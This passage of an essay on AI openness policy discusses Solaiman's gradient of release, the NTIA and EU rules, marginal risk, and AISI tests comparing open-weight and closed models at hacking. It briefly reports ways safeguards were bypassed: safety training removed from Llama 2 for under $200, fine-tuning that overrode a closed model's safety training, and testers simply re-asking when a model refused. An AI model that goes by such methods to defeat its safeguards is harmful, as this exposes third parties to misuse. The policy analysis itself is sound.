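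(810 + 123) ÷ 80 ≈ 11.7, so 12 chips

12 × $25,000 = $300,000

This leaves out servers, maintenance and staff. Running the chips continuously would add about $13,000 a year in electricity at average American prices. Serving many people at once would take more chips. Storing the weights at 8-bit precision halves their size, which reduces the number of chips needed to eight and their cost to $200,000. Renting eight chips from Hugging Face at its lowest listed price would cost about $578,000 a year, so renting makes sense mainly for short or occasional use.

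Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could get the weights, but few university departments could spend $300,000 on the 12 chips for their own copy. Most people don't need one, because other companies host Llama and sell access to it through an API. At $5 per million input tokens, $300,000 would buy 60 billion tokens.

That makes Llama affordable but gives up some of the advantages of open weights. The customer depends on a host again, has to send it any sensitive data, and may find that the host has changed the version. Hosting also lets people use one model at two levels of the gradient at the same time, whatever its developer decided. Widder, Whittaker and West's objection still applies, because somebody else owns the chips.

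Closed models can be highly accessible. In a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had run one with Python code. Far fewer had run one with code. She also mentioned the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January that year after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He needed no technical background to use a closed model, while someone with the same intentions and the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would have had to find the hardware and learn to set it up.

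Fine-tuning also makes the distinction between open and closed weights less sharp. Customers could fine-tune all four models, and *Beyond Release* cites research in which fine-tuning through an API overrode a closed model's safety training, sometimes unintentionally. But the developer of a closed model can still cut off those customers' access.

*Beyond Release* concludes that similar considerations apply to open-weight and closed-weight models. The choice of models makes that conclusion easier to reach. All four were leading systems in high demand, so companies had good reason to host them and build interfaces for them. A less popular open-weight model might have no interface or hosting, so its users would need their own hardware and much more skill.

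In the same talk, Solaiman said she "didn't think through" one part of her 2023 paper, the words "broader integration" on her diagram of the gradient. She had since seen people build open-weight models, particularly small ones such as DeepSeek's, into products and services around the world. A model's size greatly affects how easily it spreads this way. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, can run on a phone, while Llama 3.1 405B needs a rack of data-centre chips, but both count as downloadable on the original gradient.

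## Has the gradient changed how open-weight models are debated and governed?

US officials were describing openness as a gradient within about a year of Solaiman's preprint, but policy on open-weight models still depends mainly on one component, the weights.

### Who cites Solaiman and who only uses the word

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had to write it. NTIA asked for public comments the following February, and its request in the Federal Register (2024) cited Solaiman's paper twice. The request came before any comments, so NTIA's staff had found the paper themselves. They also cited a December 2023 report by Zoe Brammer of the Institute for Security and Technology, which has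 "gradient of access" in its subtitle, so Solaiman was not the only possible source of the word "gradient".

NTIA wrote in its request for comment that there were "gradients" of openness, and many commenters replied in the same terms, so their wording is weak evidence that they had read Solaiman. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, quoted NTIA's sentence about gradients in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) and named Solaiman in a footnote as one of the sources behind that sentence. The scale SIIA then described came from researchers at Stanford, including Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor. Their seven-level scale adds a level for fine-tuning through an API and separates releases by whether the licence restricts use. It also leaves out staged release, and so avoids mixing the timing of a release with the kind of access it gives.

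Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, used the phrase "gradient of openness" throughout without citing Solaiman. They quoted a 2023 paper by Widder, West and Whittaker that also describes gradients. In a footnote, they admitted that even a few models were difficult to plot on their own four-level chart. They put Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, among those without published weights, but Nobel and colleagues record that xAI had released it under an open licence ten days earlier. Trivedi and Meysenburg concluded that regulators should not base rules on such distinctions and should set common requirements for all foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks).

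Davidson (2024), then head of NTIA, was more hopeful about the idea. In a speech that March, *National Security and Open Weight Models*, he said that a "gradient of openness" might "offer broader options for policy". He didn't name an author for the idea either.

In July 2024, after receiving 332 comments, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which has a section of about a page on the spectrum of openness. In a note to that section, NTIA quoted eight commenters, including Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, and then listed Solaiman's paper as general background. It also quoted her estimate of how long research takes during a staged release. NTIA made modest use of the paper, since the report's main recommendations don't depend on her six levels.

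In December 2024 a bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives described a "continuum" of availability and transparency, and noted that developers can open some parts of a model while closing others. Nobel and colleagues quote this as an exception to the way policymakers usually treat openness. The idea resembles Solaiman's, but by then many people were making the same point. Nobel and colleagues list her paper with several others that treat openness as having many sides, including a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

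Solaiman's paper clearly reached the officials who were working on open weights. It is much harder to show that it changed what they recommended.

### The rules still centre on weights

NTIA found too little evidence to say either that restricting the release of weights was justified or that it never would be. It advised the government not to restrict release "at this time". Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* set out a plan to collect and evaluate evidence about risks and act if necessary, while keeping the option of restricting some classes of model later.

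Nobel and colleagues complain that NTIA focused almost entirely on the risks of releasing weights. They make a similar complaint about the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which they read as treating "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. They also consider the EU AI Act's idea of openness too simple.

The criticism is somewhat unfair to NTIA. The executive order had defined the subject as models with widely available weights, so NTIA did not choose that focus. NTIA also recommended encouraging audits and disclosures for powerful models, including closed ones.

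The EU AI Act's open-source exemption also depends on more than the weights. Developers of general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They can keep the training data private but must still publish a summary of it. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers must meet all the conditions to qualify, and they get no extra relief for also publishing their data and training code.

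Lawmakers still need some threshold, because developers have to know before a release whether a rule applies. NTIA's request shows how awkward setting one can be. The agency asked whether weights should count as widely available once 10,000 organisations had them, or a million, or only after open publication. SIIA declined to choose a number and recommended judging the risks of each model. That might produce better decisions, but developers would find them harder to predict.

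Open publication is a fairly natural threshold because it is easy to verify and because copied weights are hard to get back, as the LLaMA leak showed. NTIA's *AI Model Weights* points out that restrictions therefore work best on models whose weights are not yet widely available. Removing a public model's safeguards can also be cheap. NTIA cites researchers who spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 while preserving its performance. Publishing more of the training data or code does not cause a comparable loss of control.

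Nobel and colleagues reply that treating openness as all-or-nothing makes banning it look like a normal policy choice. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By their account, it would have required developers to monitor and safeguard powerful models after release. Nobody can do that once other people have copies of the weights, so the bill would have made open release of those models practically impossible without explicitly banning it.

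Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of rule. The publication of the weights is what matters for lawmakers worried about misuse that nobody can stop after release. Lawmakers who want outsiders to be able to check a model for private or illegal training data need a rule about data instead. Solaiman's gradient makes this difference easier to notice, but the main US and EU texts have made little use of it.

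### Marginal risk

Regulators who agree that the threshold belongs at downloadable weights still have to decide which models are too dangerous to release that way. They can't use the gradient to decide this, because a weak model and a powerful one can both be downloadable.

Most of the policy debate has instead used the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and NTIA adopted a version of the idea. Its report quotes supportive comments from civil-society groups and from companies such as Meta and Microsoft.

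NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if releasing a model's weights makes that risk greater in each of three comparisons. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that can write convincing phishing emails. The first comparison is with similar models whose weights are closed. If criminals can get equally good emails from a hosted chatbot, publishing the weights adds little risk. The second is with smaller models and with technology other than AI, such as search engines. The third is with weights that are already public, which criminals can keep using whatever the government decides about the new model.

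How much risk open models add depends heavily on the type of harm. According to SIIA's summary of what Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had found by early 2024, open models seemed to give someone planning a biological attack no more useful information than an ordinary internet search. The added risk from automatically finding software flaws was low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But open models considerably increased the risk of people creating sexual images of real people without their consent. Trivedi and Meysenburg, who otherwise thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risks, made a similar exception for sexual images of children created with versions of Stable Diffusion.

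NTIA's remit was also too narrow to cover those image generators. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while NTIA notes that the largest version of Stable Diffusion had only about 3 billion. NTIA discussed the harm anyway, but a rule based on the order's definition would not have applied to the models used to cause it.

Marginal risk is an imperfect guide to release because each new set of public weights becomes part of the baseline for the next decision. Ten releases could each look acceptable because they add only a little risk, yet together add a lot. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another, but it gave no method for limiting the total risk.

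Evidence also tends to come late, because researchers mostly study models that are already public and can say little about what the next one will add. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious risk might appear only after the model that causes it has been released. If that model's weights are public, the proof can only inform later decisions.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

NTIA recommended that the government track how long abilities that first appear in leading closed models take to reach open ones. The delay gives people time to prepare. Estimates in the comments NTIA received in 2024 ranged from about six months to a year and a half, while Meta said no general estimate was possible.

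By 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute was directly measuring how far leading open-weight models lagged behind the frontier in hacking. Its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months. The institute's internal tests in 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

The two ends of that range come from different tests. In the first, the institute gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months earlier. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which takes 32 steps to complete and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got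 about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, nearly seven months before it.

AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them and nobody was defending the simulated networks. It also did not try especially hard to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest. The estimate applies only to hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months in general ability, based on outside data, and Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate of about three months by the research group Epoch AI.

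The open-weight models' lower cost makes the gap less reassuring. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, however. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task.

A model can add risk without being the most capable one available. GLM-5.2 was no better at hacking than a closed Opus model that people had been using for months. But Anthropic can monitor and ban Opus users, while nobody can do that to someone running GLM-5.2 privately. By NTIA's first comparison, the lack of these safeguards can make the open-weight model riskier even when the two are equally good at hacking.

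AISI describes the gap as a short window in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 relied on the same reasoning. If the usual gap had applied, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned against such forecasts because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and AISI could not tell from its tests how quickly others would repeat it. Later US government tests supported this caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese models were improving at hacking but were still well behind the leading American ones.

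### Who publishes weights now

The leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, which few people in the American debate of 2024 had planned for. In 2024, Trivedi and Meysenburg argued that supporting open models would help isolate China, whose system of government they thought largely hostile to openness. In 2026, AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the candidates for the open-weight model most capable at hacking, and planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 next.

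The availability of Chinese open-weight models weakens the case for a purely national restriction, because people could still download them if the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights. The research organisation RAND had raised this point in its comment to NTIA, advising officials to consider which foreign developers could build equally capable models. A restriction would still make sense for a model much more capable than any already public, since the marginal risk of releasing it is likely to be greatest.

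OpenAI, a company known for closed models, released gpt-oss with public weights in August 2025 but kept its strongest models closed. In 2024 it had told NTIA that keeping control of its models had let it work with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running their own copies. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might have been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Meta was becoming more cautious at about the same time. Mark Zuckerberg, who had called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

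In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face, the company where Solaiman wrote her paper, gave supporters of open weights a practical argument. When staff wanted an AI model's help in responding, a commercial model refused, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with the help of open-weight models, though doing so was difficult.

Defenders often have to examine the same malicious code and software flaws as attackers, and a hosted model's safeguards may not be able to distinguish between the two groups. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without persuading a supplier that its purpose was legitimate. An attacker could just as freely use the open-weight model that AISI had found most capable at hacking. Gating could also have solved Hugging Face's problem if the company had already been approved to use a less restricted model, as Anthropic's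 partners are with Mythos 5. But a company under attack may not have time to wait for approval.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the platform, which holds over 3 million models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. He also described Nvidia as the platform's largest contributor of open models and data, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026).

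The purchase matters for access even if Huang keeps every promise. GitHub had pointed out to NTIA that most material posted online stays obscure, and that platforms largely determine whether people find a model. Nvidia already sells many of the chips that run open-weight models, and it would also own the main place where people look for them. A model whose weights were published elsewhere would still count as downloadable on Solaiman's gradient, but far fewer people might find it.
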